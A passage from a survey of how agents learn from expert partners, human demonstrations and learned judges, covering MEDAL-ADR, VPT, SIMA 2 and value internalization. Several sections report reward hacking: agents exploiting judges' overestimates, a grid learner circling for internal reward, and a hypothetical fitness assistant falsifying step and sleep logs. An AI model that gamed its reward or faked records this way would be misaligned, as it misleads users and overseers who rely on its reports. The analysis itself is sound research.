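This differs from reward hacking because the agent lost points under the designers' scoring, which was correct, whereas the NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle collected its reward. In training, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" led to the same actions, so the reward didn't favor either rule. The two rules led to different actions only when the partner was wrong.

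The DeepMind team found that MEDAL-ADR could not solve the task without a bot, so it may have lacked the ability to discover the right order after abandoning the anti-expert. Shah and colleagues, however, count an ability as present if a little extra training would bring it out, and the agents in the small, flat world did learn to find orders for themselves. MEDAL-ADR could also have done better without finding the order, if it had stopped entering spheres.

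### Why it kept following

The agent's network no longer changes after training, so lost points can alter its behaviour only as an input, and only if it has already learned to respond to them. The DeepMind team had noticed the problem before the anti-expert test. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes an agent that followed an incorrect demonstration and kept repeating it after the bot had gone. The team found this unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

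If 1 in 100 partners is an anti-expert, and an ordinary expert leads the way to a wrong sphere 5% of the time, then one lost point raises the chance that the partner is an anti-expert from 1% to about 17%. A second lost point in a row raises it to 80%, and a third to 99%. An agent trained in such a world would have good reason to leave after two or three mistakes. But if no partner in training was an anti-expert, the starting chance is effectively zero, and no number of lost points raises it.

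The team also found a unit in the network that became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. The unit responded less strongly to a sphere that took away a point, but only when the expert was absent. This is consistent with the agent giving less weight to bad results when the expert is present, although the observation comes from a few example episodes and does not prove that the unit controlled the agent's choices.

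ADR may also have contributed, because it adjusted the worlds to keep CT high and so kept the agent in situations where it depended on the expert. An agent allowed to reach the final stage, where it tests orders for itself, might have abandoned a bad partner sooner. Neither paper reports a test of this.

### Would unreliable partners in training fix it?

The DeepMind team proposed training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy and when to explore alone. They did not test the idea. Shah and colleagues repeated the suggestion but did not test it on MEDAL-ADR either.

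They did test more varied training in CoinRun, a platform game where the player has to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. When they placed the coin at random within the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere. This supports the idea that more varied training helps, but a coin's position is much easier to vary than the ways a partner can mislead an agent. Shah and colleagues warn that designers may be unable to anticipate every kind of variety that matters.

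*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), a study of how agents accumulate knowledge over generations, uses part of the proposed remedy in training. It adds an adjustable amount of random noise to the expert's policy to encourage agents to learn that others may be wrong and to copy selectively. But noise may not be enough to prepare an agent for an anti-expert. MEDAL-ADR coped with a fair amount of noise without having trained on it, yet still followed the anti-expert. A moderately noisy expert makes occasional mistakes on a mostly correct route, so following it still earns reward. To learn when to stop following, an agent probably needs to train with some partners that are wrong consistently enough that following them loses points.

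A convincing test would compare agents trained only with reliable experts to agents trained with a mix of reliable and misleading ones, pairing both groups with kinds of bad partner that neither had met. It would also measure whether the second group still follows good experts, because an agent that ignored everyone would avoid being misled but could not follow a good expert either.

### An open world where watching experts did not help

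GoalCycle3D suits copying unusually well because the expert has the one piece of information the agent lacks. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tried a more varied setting, Multi-Agent Craftax, a game resembling Minecraft in which agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Each agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, plus a small reward or penalty when its health changes.

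The researchers trained new agents alongside experts that had already learned the game. Some agents could see the experts throughout, some only for the first 50 steps of each episode, and some not at all. In the last case, the experts were present but invisible, so that all the agents could benefit equally from any tools the experts left behind. Some agents also trained with an auxiliary loss for predicting what other players would do.

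| What the agent could see | Average achievements | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 15.44 | – |
| Expert for first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Expert throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |

CT was −0.056 without the auxiliary loss and −0.010 with it, each with an uncertainty of about 0.08. The agents therefore showed no sign of learning from the experts. Ye and colleagues conclude that the field needs better methods of social learning.

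The experiment had little chance of detecting such learning, however. The experts averaged 15.84 achievements, only 0.4 more than agents that could not see them. An agent that matched the experts would have had a CT of 0.4/15.84, or about 0.025, which is well within the uncertainty. A fairer test would need experts that are much better than the learners. The comparison with MEDAL-ADR is also inexact, because the DeepMind team tested one trained agent with and without an expert, while Ye and colleagues trained separate agents for each condition and did not use all of MEDAL-ADR's ingredients.

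Distance was another obstacle, because an agent can copy only what it can see. The agents did not stay close together on their own. When the researchers added a bonus for staying within view of one another, the agents did so but earned less task reward and fewer achievements. The researchers suggest that following others took time away from exploring and collecting materials, and that the agents learned too little from watching to make up for it.

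The agents did benefit from one another in a different way. Those that learned from scratch in groups were more likely than an agent playing alone to reach some of the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace. When they used a crafting table, it was their own less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random among four agents' tables. Using another agent's table saves the wood needed to build one and requires no imitation. Better results in a group are therefore not enough to show that agents are learning by watching.

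### When copying pays

Ye and colleagues cite a 2010 computer tournament in which strategies could copy others or try options for themselves. Those that copied more did better, and the most successful copied on over 90% of their turns. Copying worked because the other players were also trying to win, so their actions were usually worth copying. An anti-expert's actions are not, and MEDAL-ADR had no experience with such partners.

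*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) notes that people often copy successful or prestigious individuals without working out what they are thinking. It simulates agents that learn alone or by watching an expert, to test whether simple copying can give them knowledge that carries over to new conditions. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) deals with tasks that are new to everyone, so an agent has no expert to copy and must learn from others who are still learning.

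MEDAL-ADR did not see its partner's score, so it could not simply copy whoever was successful. It would have had to judge the partner by the rewards it received itself while following.

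## Human demonstrations plus task reward in Minecraft and other game worlds

The agents in GoalCycle3D followed an expert only because doing so earned them points. Designers can also train an agent to imitate people directly and add task reward afterwards. Imitation gives the agent skills that it would almost never find by trial and error, and the reward then directs those skills towards a goal. The agent has to keep the human skills long enough for them to earn reward, without keeping the human mistakes.

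Minecraft is a 3D game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings. It has no fixed final task, but players make tools in a rough order. A wooden pickaxe lets them mine stone, and several steps later an iron pickaxe lets them mine diamonds. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes of starting a new game. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes.

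The agent used a mouse and keyboard, as people do, and chose 20 actions per second. A player facing a tree has to attack it for 60 actions in a row to gather one log. An agent that attacked at random half the time would manage 60 attacks in a row about once in a billion billion attempts.

### Working out the actions in online videos

People have posted huge numbers of Minecraft videos online, but a video shows only the screen and not which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues inferred the missing actions as follows:

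1. They paid people to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements, which produced 1,962 hours of labelled play.
2. They trained a network, called an inverse dynamics model, to infer each action from the frames before and after it. On new recordings it got 90.6% of keypresses right.
3. They searched the web for Minecraft videos and filtered 270,000 hours down to about 70,000, removing other game modes and videos with logos or the player's face on screen. The inverse dynamics model then labelled the actions.
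4. They trained a policy to predict each labelled action from the current and earlier frames only.

Training the inverse dynamics model is much easier than training the policy because the model also uses the frames that come after an action. If the next frame shows an open inventory, the player has just pressed the inventory key. A policy doesn't have the next frame, so it has to infer what the player intends to do. The inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings.

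The policy learned by minimising

−Σ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the labelled action at step t and o₁ to oₜ are the frames so far. As in fitting a reward model, confident mistakes cost the most. No game score enters the formula.

The resulting policy could chop trees, swim and hunt animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further training on videos of people starting a new game raised the policy's rate by a factor of 2.5.

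The policy also copied human habits that don't help an agent. People press nothing in 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting or fetching a drink. Early versions of the policy were often idle more than 95% of the time, so the researchers removed many of the idle frames from the training data.

### Item rewards and a fading penalty

Baker and colleagues then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Later items earned more, and the researchers capped the reward for most items so that the agent would not spend its time collecting planks. Collecting every rewarded item up to an iron pickaxe earned 24 points. The first diamond pickaxe, including the three diamonds it requires, added 16.

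These rewards could still mislead the agent. The fastest way to get stone is to dig straight down after making a wooden pickaxe, but an agent that does so leaves behind the crafting table it needs for a stone pickaxe.

To preserve the human skills, Baker and colleagues added a KL penalty. Leaving aside the details of the learning algorithm, the agent maximises

expected item reward − ρ·KL(π_human, π_agent)

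with KL(π_human, π_agent) = Σ π_human(a)·ln(π_human(a)/π_agent(a)), summed over the possible actions. Here π_human is a frozen copy of the imitating policy and ρ is the penalty's weight. The penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability for an action that people do take approaches zero. In this design, the demonstrations continue to shape the agent through the penalty, even though none of its reward comes from imitation.

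The penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus. When the agent has no reason to prefer any action, it therefore imitates people instead of choosing at random, and human behavior is far more likely to lead somewhere new in Minecraft.

The penalty's weight, ρ, started at 0.2, and the software multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, halving it about every 1,400 rounds. Baker and colleagues wanted the penalty to protect skills early on and eventually let the agent maximise its reward, even if that meant behaving unlike a person. The penalty was still present when training ended after about 4,000 rounds, with ρ at about 0.027, or about 14% of its starting value.

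The table compares their four main training runs.

| Starting policy | KL penalty? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | No (entropy bonus) | Almost no reward, never gathers logs reliably |
| Imitates all the videos | Yes | Reward of about 13, reaches iron ore and furnaces |
| Also trained on new-game videos | Yes | Reward of about 25, makes a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |
| Also trained on new-game videos | No | Stalls after 100,000 episodes, gets no further than crafting tables |

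The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57% and 15% of episodes, but they made a diamond pickaxe in 12%, nearly five times as often as the agent. People who found a diamond usually went on to make a diamond pickaxe, while the agent did so only about one time in eight.

Without the penalty, the agent learned to get only the four items the imitating policy could already get. Baker and colleagues think it forgot how to make later items while learning to chop wood. The same network weights serve many skills, so training that improves one can damage another that the agent is not yet using. The researchers also had to lower the learning rate in this run, because at the normal rate the agent didn't even learn to gather logs. They tried five rates and reported the best, which makes the comparison reasonably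 fair. However, each result comes from a single run because of the cost.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reports a similar problem in NetHack, where agents trained by imitation quickly lost some of their abilities when reinforcement learning began. Agents that relearned these abilities often ended up with a different solution, so they had gained little from their original training.

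Reinforcement learning may also have made the Minecraft agent less versatile. On a later set of Minecraft tasks, *GROOT* (2023) found that OpenAI's policy trained on videos of newly started games did better than the same policy after further training on item rewards. The paper attributes this to the exploratory play in those videos, which helped with exploration tasks. Neither version could take instructions, so both ranked low.

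### How strong should the penalty be?

Baker and colleagues found that a weight that was too high stopped the agent from pursuing its reward properly, and one that was too low did not protect its skills. To see why, suppose that in a given situation the imitating policy chops wood 90% of the time and works on a pickaxe 10% of the time. Chopping wood earns a reward of 1. Working on the pickaxe earns nothing until the agent has chosen it three times in a row, so the agent values it at 0 at first.

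Let p be the agent's probability of choosing the pickaxe. Maximising expected reward minus the penalty gives

0.1/p − 0.9/(1 − p) = 1/ρ

Once the agent has discovered the reward, suppose that it values each of the three choices at 3. The right-hand side then becomes −2/ρ. Solving both equations for three weights gives:

| Weight ρ | Chooses pickaxe before finding the reward | Does so three times in a row | Chooses pickaxe after finding the reward |
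|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 1 in 1,300,000 | 96% |
| 1 | 5.1% | 1 in 7,400 | 59% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 1 in 1,300 | 12% |

With a weak penalty, the agent would make excellent use of the reward but almost never finds it. With a strong one, it finds the reward a thousand times as often, yet continues to chop wood 88% of the time even though it knows that the pickaxe is worth three times as much. A penalty that starts at 10 and fades to 0.1 gets the benefit of both, provided it doesn't fade before the agent has found the reward. (The right weights depend on the scale of the rewards, so these can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.2.)

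The penalty can only preserve skills the agent has already learned by imitation. The agent that started from the full set of videos never learned to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues suspect that it was initially too unlikely to do so, even when it had the materials.

### SIMA 2: people's examples and checked tasks

OpenAI's agent had a single goal and a hand-written reward. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained an agent to follow instructions in everyday language, such as "Go to the campfire", in many games. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini AI models that sees the screen and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It can also reason in words and talk to the user.

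Most of its training data came from people playing games. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The paired method ensures that the instruction caused the actions, whereas a description written later may not match what the player had in mind. A larger Gemini model added examples of reasoning and dialogue to a small part of the data.

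The SIMA Team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved starting point in a game, an instruction and a function that tested whether the agent had succeeded. People suggested many of the tasks while exploring the games, and the team kept only those that a person could finish within the time limit. The agent earned reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the game. Some tasks had extra rewards to make the agent better at following instructions.

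In describing this stage, the SIMA Team mentions no KL penalty towards the imitating policy. To preserve Gemini's general abilities, the team mixed ordinary, non-game data into the imitation stage, but this only partly worked. SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. The team calls this a minor regression, though a drop of almost a fifth in the science score seems more than minor. Most of the loss came from the imitation stage, and the mathematics score partly recovered during reinforcement learning.

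In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. It was weakest at combat. Gemini models without the game training succeeded on only 3.2% to 7.0% of the tasks that software could check, so the underlying model alone does not explain SIMA 2's skill.

The team also tested SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of Minecraft task. It had kept both games out of training. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in both. It succeeded at least once on 26 of the Minecraft tasks, compared with two for SIMA 1. People new to these games succeeded on about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks at their first attempt. The SIMA Team warns against reading too much into the comparison between people and the agent, because people often failed by running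 out of time, while the agent failed by exploring poorly.

SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft before, but Gemini had already learned about the game from the internet. ASKA, first released in 2024, is therefore a fairer test of how SIMA 2 handles an unfamiliar game.

### Tasks set and scored by Gemini

Writing a check for every possible task in every game would take too long. For the next stage, the SIMA Team used Gemini to do this work, in a cycle:

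1. One Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it went about it. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle begins again.

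The Gemini judge is a reward model. Researchers adjusted its instructions until its scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

The SIMA Team first tested the scoring alone, using a fixed list of ASKA tasks such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several cycles, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

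The same judge supplied the reward and scored these results, so the scores would also have risen if the agent had learned to produce videos that the judge overrated. The scores combine completion with directness, so an agent might beat a person by wandering less without completing more tasks. The team already had software checks for ASKA from its earlier tests, and running them before and after this training would have given an independent measure.

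A second experiment gives better evidence that the agent improved. This time Gemini also chose the tasks, and the team asked it to focus on skills needed to progress in the game. Afterwards, a person gave the agent instructions in a new game to see how far it could get. It got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour. Whether the agent built a shelter doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, so at least some of the improvement was real.

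The SIMA Team also ran the cycle in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D worlds as the agent moves through them. In urban scenes, SIMA 2 practised finding things such as a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. This suggests that it learned more than the layout of particular places, but Gemini again assigned the scores.

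Google DeepMind's announcement *SIMA 2* (2025) describes the cycle as working "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". This is true of the new practice data, but the agent began with skills learned from human players, and people had calibrated the judge and told the task-setting model what to emphasise.

### When the judge is wrong

An agent rarely succeeds when it starts learning a new skill, and when success is rare, most of the attempts that even a fairly accurate judge accepts can be failures. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, reports that its model judges had a false positive rate of 16.7% and a false negative rate of 18.4%, measured against human judgments. If a judge with these error rates scores 1,000 attempts, of which 100 truly succeed, it accepts about 82 of the successes and 150 of the 900 failures, so about 65% of the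 attempts it accepts are failures. If half the attempts succeed, the figure drops to 17%.

Judges often make this kind of error about whether a task is finished. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a Gemini model for robotics that gave full marks to a robot holding a toy monkey above a towel, as if it had already put the toy down. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm entirely on the judgements of a model that watched its videos. The arm collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

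Their remedy uses human demonstrations to correct the judge. A second model rewrites the judge's instructions, tests them on a handful of demonstrations and keeps any version that makes fewer mistakes. Because the test penalizes false positives far more than missed successes, the search sometimes settled on instructions that made the judge reject everything, and the researchers had to repeat it from several starting points. A simpler option is to accept an attempt only when the judge is confident that it succeeded. In *VLAW* (2026), requiring the judge to give "yes" a probability above 80% greatly reduced false positives in a sample of 40.

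An agent's success rate can rise even when the judge scoring it is flawed. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using scores from a judge called Robometer as the reward. True success rose from 17% to 27%, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, up from 14% to 25%. When the simulator's own check was the reward instead, success rose by a similar amount and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed. Robots trained on Robometer's scores showed the same fault in the real world.

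Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Most failures involved little movement and scored badly. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored much higher than a typical attempt and only slightly lower than opening the right one.

A KL penalty doesn't solve this. Luo and colleagues use the version that measures the divergence in the opposite direction from OpenAI's, for which the best policy has a simple form:

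new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. If β = 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its type, the formula predicts 30% success and 23% wrong drawers, which is close to the actual result. A larger β makes both changes smaller, but wrong drawers still become more common because they score above average.

This suggests a test that designers can run before training. They label a few hundred of the agent's attempts by hand, then compare the judge's average score for each kind of failure with its average score for the attempts that failure could replace. In nine studies, Luo and colleagues found that the test correctly predicted whether training would make wrong-object failures more common. For SIMA 2, designers would check how Gemini scores an attempt that ends at the wrong building or puts out the wrong fire.

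### Choosing tasks by learning progress

In the ASKA experiment, the task-setting model received evaluation results for SIMA 2 and directed practice towards the agent's weaker skills. For example, SIMA 2 initially struggled with ASKA's unusual crafting menu and learned to use it after focused practice. The SIMA Team also proposes tracking the agent's performance during an episode and choosing tasks on which it is likely to make progress, but reports no experiment that tests this.

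The two rules can select different tasks. Suppose that over the last few cycles the agent's success rate stayed at 2% on hunting deer, rose from 30% to 50% on crafting and stayed at 95% on gathering sticks. A rule that favours weak skills selects hunting, which may be too hard for the agent for now, while a rule that favours learning progress selects crafting until the agent stops improving at it.

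Learning progress would still depend on the judge. If the agent learned to fool the judge, its scores on that task would rise quickly and the rule would assign more of the same task. The SIMA Team also suggests that an agent could keep inventing and learning tasks endlessly, and that its skills could transfer to robots. So far, the team has demonstrated self-improvement in one commercial game and in generated worlds where the tasks mainly involved finding things. SIMA 2 still has a short memory and struggles with long, multi-step tasks, which would limit the tasks it could usefully set itself.

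## Rewards learned from a caregiver or a user

SIMA 2 could practise without people because a Gemini model judged its attempts. An agent can also do without a person by learning what that person used to reward and then rewarding itself. Children may do something similar when they keep tidying up after a parent has stopped praising them for it. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) presents a small simulation of this process, in which a caregiver rewards a learner for a while and then leaves for good.

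### When the caregiver leaves

The learner moves around a 5×5 grid that contains a green square and three obstacles. At each step it can turn by 90 degrees or move forward one square, and an episode lasts up to 20 steps. Each forward move reduces its reward by 0.045. The caregiver, which is part of the software, gives the learner a reward of 0.4 when it reaches the green square, and the software then shuffles the grid. The environment gives no reward for reaching the square, so only the caregiver's reward makes it a goal.

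Without detours, even a trip from one corner to the opposite one earns a small net reward. It takes eight forward moves and incurs a total penalty of 0.36. The learner, trained with PPO, improved steadily while the caregiver was present. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the learner soon stopped reaching the square.

Further training taught this learner to stop, whereas Baker and colleagues attribute the Minecraft agent's loss of skills to forgetting. Each forward move now carried a penalty of 0.045 and led to no reward, so the best available total was 0, which a learner can get by turning on the spot. Any reinforcement learning algorithm that works properly should end up with a policy like this.

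The learner would have kept visiting the square if its network had stopped changing when the caregiver left, so this problem arises only for agents that keep learning. MEDAL-ADR, whose network was fixed, had the opposite problem of continuing to follow the anti-expert.

### Copying the caregiver's reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the learner a second network, which predicts the caregiver's reward and supplies it when the caregiver is absent. The learner's total reward at each step is

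U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

- R_e is the reward from the environment, which here is only the cost of moving.
- R_s is the caregiver's reward, 0.4 at the green square and 0 elsewhere.
- P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when the caregiver is absent.
- R_i is the second network's prediction of what the caregiver would have given.

P acts as a switch, so the learner never receives R_s and R_i together. Suppose the green square is three moves away. With the caregiver present, the learner earns 0.4 − 3 × 0.045 = 0.265 for the trip. It earns the same without the caregiver if the network predicts 0.4 for the last move and 0 for the others. If the network predicted only 0.1 for the last move, the learner would lose 0.035 on the trip and would do better to stay where it was.

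The second network is a reward model, like the one Christiano and colleagues trained on human comparisons. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's terms, its output is internal but not intrinsic, because it substitutes for someone else's judgement.

While the caregiver was present, the software stored the rewards the learner received. The network learned to predict them from the state and action by minimising the average squared error. This measure is misleading because the caregiver gives no reward at most steps. If the caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 at 1 step in 100, a useless network that always predicts zero has an average squared error of only 0.4²/100 = 0.0016. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner therefore balanced the training examples so that rewards of different sizes were equally represented. If half the examples are rewarded steps, the same network has an error of 0.08.

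Learning from numbers also sets the zero point of the reward, which comparisons leave undefined. The caregiver gives ordinary steps a zero, so the network learns to predict no reward for them. The zero point matters because the learner has to weigh the predicted reward against the penalty for moving.

Across ten runs, the learner with the reward model kept reaching the green square as often, on average, as a learner whose caregiver had stayed.

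### More obstacles, and another player to help

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner next tested whether the learner could use the copied reward to learn something new. The caregiver trained it for 6,000 episodes in grids with one obstacle. The learner then had 6,000 episodes in grids with five obstacles, with only the reward model to guide it. They compared it with two other learners, scoring each by the reward that the caregiver would have given in 100 new episodes:

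- The "frozen" learner stopped learning after the one-obstacle grids.
- The "oracle" learner continued in the five-obstacle grids with the caregiver's real rewards.

The learner with the reward model did significantly better than the frozen one (p < 0.05). Its score did not differ significantly from the oracle's (p = 0.32), though with ten runs that doesn't prove the two were equally good. The pattern was similar in a few hand-designed layouts, except for one on which all three did about as well as possible.

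The policy has to find a route around the obstacles, while the reward model only has to recognise a move that ends on the green square. Extra obstacles make the route harder to find but don't change what that last move looks like, so the reward model can stay accurate in grids where the policy fails. The policy can then improve by learning from its rewards.

The caregiver wanted the same thing in both kinds of grid, which made the test easier. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner mention earlier work in which reward models trained on comparisons often learned accidental correlations instead of the real cause of the reward. Their own grids gave little opportunity for this because the green square appeared in random places. A harder test would add a second green object that the caregiver ignores.

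In another experiment, the caregiver rewards the learner for helping a second player. This player, controlled by a fixed program, heads for the green square whenever its path is clear, but a boulder always blocks its way. The learner can pick up the boulder and put it down elsewhere. The caregiver rewards the learner only when the other player reaches the square.

When the caregiver left after 2,400 episodes, the learner without a reward model stopped helping, while the one with a reward model continued to help in new grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to the "warm glow" that people feel when they act generously. The reward model had learned to recognise one event, and clearing the path was the only way to cause it, so the simulation doesn't show that the learner values the other player's success in any wider sense.

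The timing of the reward also matters. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a real caregiver might naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, since the learner's part is then done. A simple learner would conclude that moving boulders was the goal. It could then earn more reward by repeatedly picking up and putting down the same boulder than by helping anyone. To avoid this, a learner needs to tell whether praise is for a useful step or for the final result.

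### Loops that earn internal reward

The copied reward can also teach the learner the wrong behavior. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward model on one twelfth of the data and then removed the caregiver. The learner earned more internal reward but reached the green square less and less often, which they describe as reward hacking. In the example they show, it moves in loops and never reaches the square.

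Small errors in the reward model could produce such a loop. One lap around a block of four squares takes four forward moves and four turns, and incurs a penalty of 4 × 0.045 = 0.18. The lap's net reward is positive if the model overestimates the reward by more than 0.0225 per step on average, which is less than 6% of the caregiver's reward. If the average overestimate is 0.05, 20 steps of circling give the learner 1.00 − 0.45 = 0.55, about twice what it gets from a single trip to a green square three moves away.

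Potential-based shaping can't cause this problem because its extra rewards cancel out over a loop, whereas a neural network's predictions aren't guaranteed to.

Each time Rong and Kleiman-Weiner doubled the number of rewards in the training data, the reward model's error on new examples fell by about a factor of ten. The undertrained model had one twelfth of the data, which is about 3.6 halvings, so if this pattern held throughout, its error was nearly 4,000 times as large. They describe the learner's behaviour at only this one reduced amount, so it is unclear how much data it needs to avoid the loops.

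Average error can also be a poor guide to safety. It measures how well the model predicts on typical examples, but the learner searches for steps that the model overestimates and repeats them. A model that is accurate almost everywhere can still fail if the learner finds the exceptions. The judges of game-playing agents and robots had the same weakness.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner use the link between data and accuracy to suggest when a learner is ready for independence. If B(n) is the benefit of a reward model trained on n social rewards and C(n) is the cost of providing them, the caregiver should stop when

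∂B/∂n < ∂C/∂n

That is, the caregiver should stop when one more reward would improve the model too little to justify giving it. Suppose the model's error is 1 after 1,000 rewards, 0.1 after 2,000 and 0.01 after 4,000. The second thousand rewards reduce the error by 0.9 and the next two thousand by only 0.09, so the average improvement per reward is a twentieth as large. The rule seems reasonable if the benefit grows smoothly with accuracy. The loops suggest that the benefit may not grow this way, because a slight overestimate does no harm until it makes circling rewarding.

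### How much a 5×5 grid can show

The experiment shows that an agent can sustain socially rewarded behaviour by copying the reward, but not whether people do this. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that people in different cultures enjoy very different things, such as food so spicy that others find it painful, and argue that people must learn much of what they find rewarding. This supports the idea of learned rewards in general, but not specifically the mechanism they propose. A child might keep tidying up out of habit, because other people still approve, or because a parent might find out. The grid experiments don't test these explanations.

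The simulated caregiver is also far simpler than a parent. It gives an exact numerical reward at the right moment, never makes a mistake, and leaves all at once. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that people often use praise and punishment to communicate, so a learner has to interpret them.

They see a resemblance to how companies train language models, where human raters take the caregiver's role and a reward model learns from their judgements. The reward model in the grid has a much easier task, because it receives the whole grid as input and the caregiver's reward depends on a single event. A rater judging an answer may care about accuracy, tone, safety and much else. There is no reason to expect the error of a language model's reward model to fall tenfold with each doubling of the data. The agent's exploitation of the learned reward is more likely to carry over, since researchers have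 also seen this in larger systems.

### Letting the user's feedback set the weights

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's caregiver never comes back to correct the reward model. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a design in which the user stays involved and the reward function keeps changing.

Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems have relied too heavily on what they call human prejudgement, in which a person judges an action before seeing its consequences. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe without tasting the cake. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a better recipe that the expert underrates. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which measure the consequences of the agent's actions. Examples include a person's resting heart rate, exam results and the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

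People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting whether they enjoyed the cake or how bad their headache is. By this definition, the caregiver in the grid gives a grounded reward because it responds when the learner reaches the square, not to the learner's plan for getting there.

No single measurement covers everything a user might want, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that depends on the user's goal. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output one number as the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. The network would then be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction.

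The design has two levels. Write r_w for the reward function with settings w, and π_w for the policy that the agent learns from it:

Lower level: π_w = the policy with the highest expected total of r_w

Upper level: choose w so that the user's feedback on π_w is as good as possible

In the Atari and NetHack experiments, designers chose the mixing weights and added the signals together, but here the social signal determines how the other signals are combined. The lower level can use a constant supply of measurements, while the upper level needs the user's opinion only occasionally. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of autonomous learning this way.

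They give no formula for r_w, but a simple weighted sum shows how the correction could work. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward is the number of recorded steps per day (in thousands) plus a weight times the hours of recorded sleep. It can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward with sleep weight 1 | Reward with sleep weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard training | 16 | 6 | 22 | 40 |
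| Moderate training | 10 | 8 | 18 | 42 |
| Moderate training, with false steps added to the log | 30 | 8 | 38 | 62 |

If the assistant can't alter the log, it starts with hard training. When the user reports being exhausted, the upper level raises the weight on sleep, and the assistant switches to moderate training once that weight exceeds 3.

Changing the weights does not solve the problem if the assistant can alter the log, because the third plan beats both honest plans for any positive weights. The upper level could ignore steps, but then the assistant would have a reason to falsify the sleep record. A neural network could do better than a weighted sum, for example by counting steps only when the user's heart rate also rises. That would exclude the false steps until the assistant learned to alter the heart-rate record too.

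Silver and Sutton claim that users can often correct a bad reward function by trial and error. Their example is an agent that maximises paperclip production, a standard illustration of a harmful goal. Signs of human concern could prompt a change to its reward function before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone gaming the system. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone over long periods.

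Silver and Sutton's proposal is a sketch, without an algorithm or an experiment. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which signal should take priority when two conflict. Saying that the reward function will adapt doesn't answer either question.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2025. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future agents will probably learn mainly from experience, but says their proposal leaves the central problem unsolved, which is that nobody knows how to write a reward function that a highly capable agent could maximise safely.

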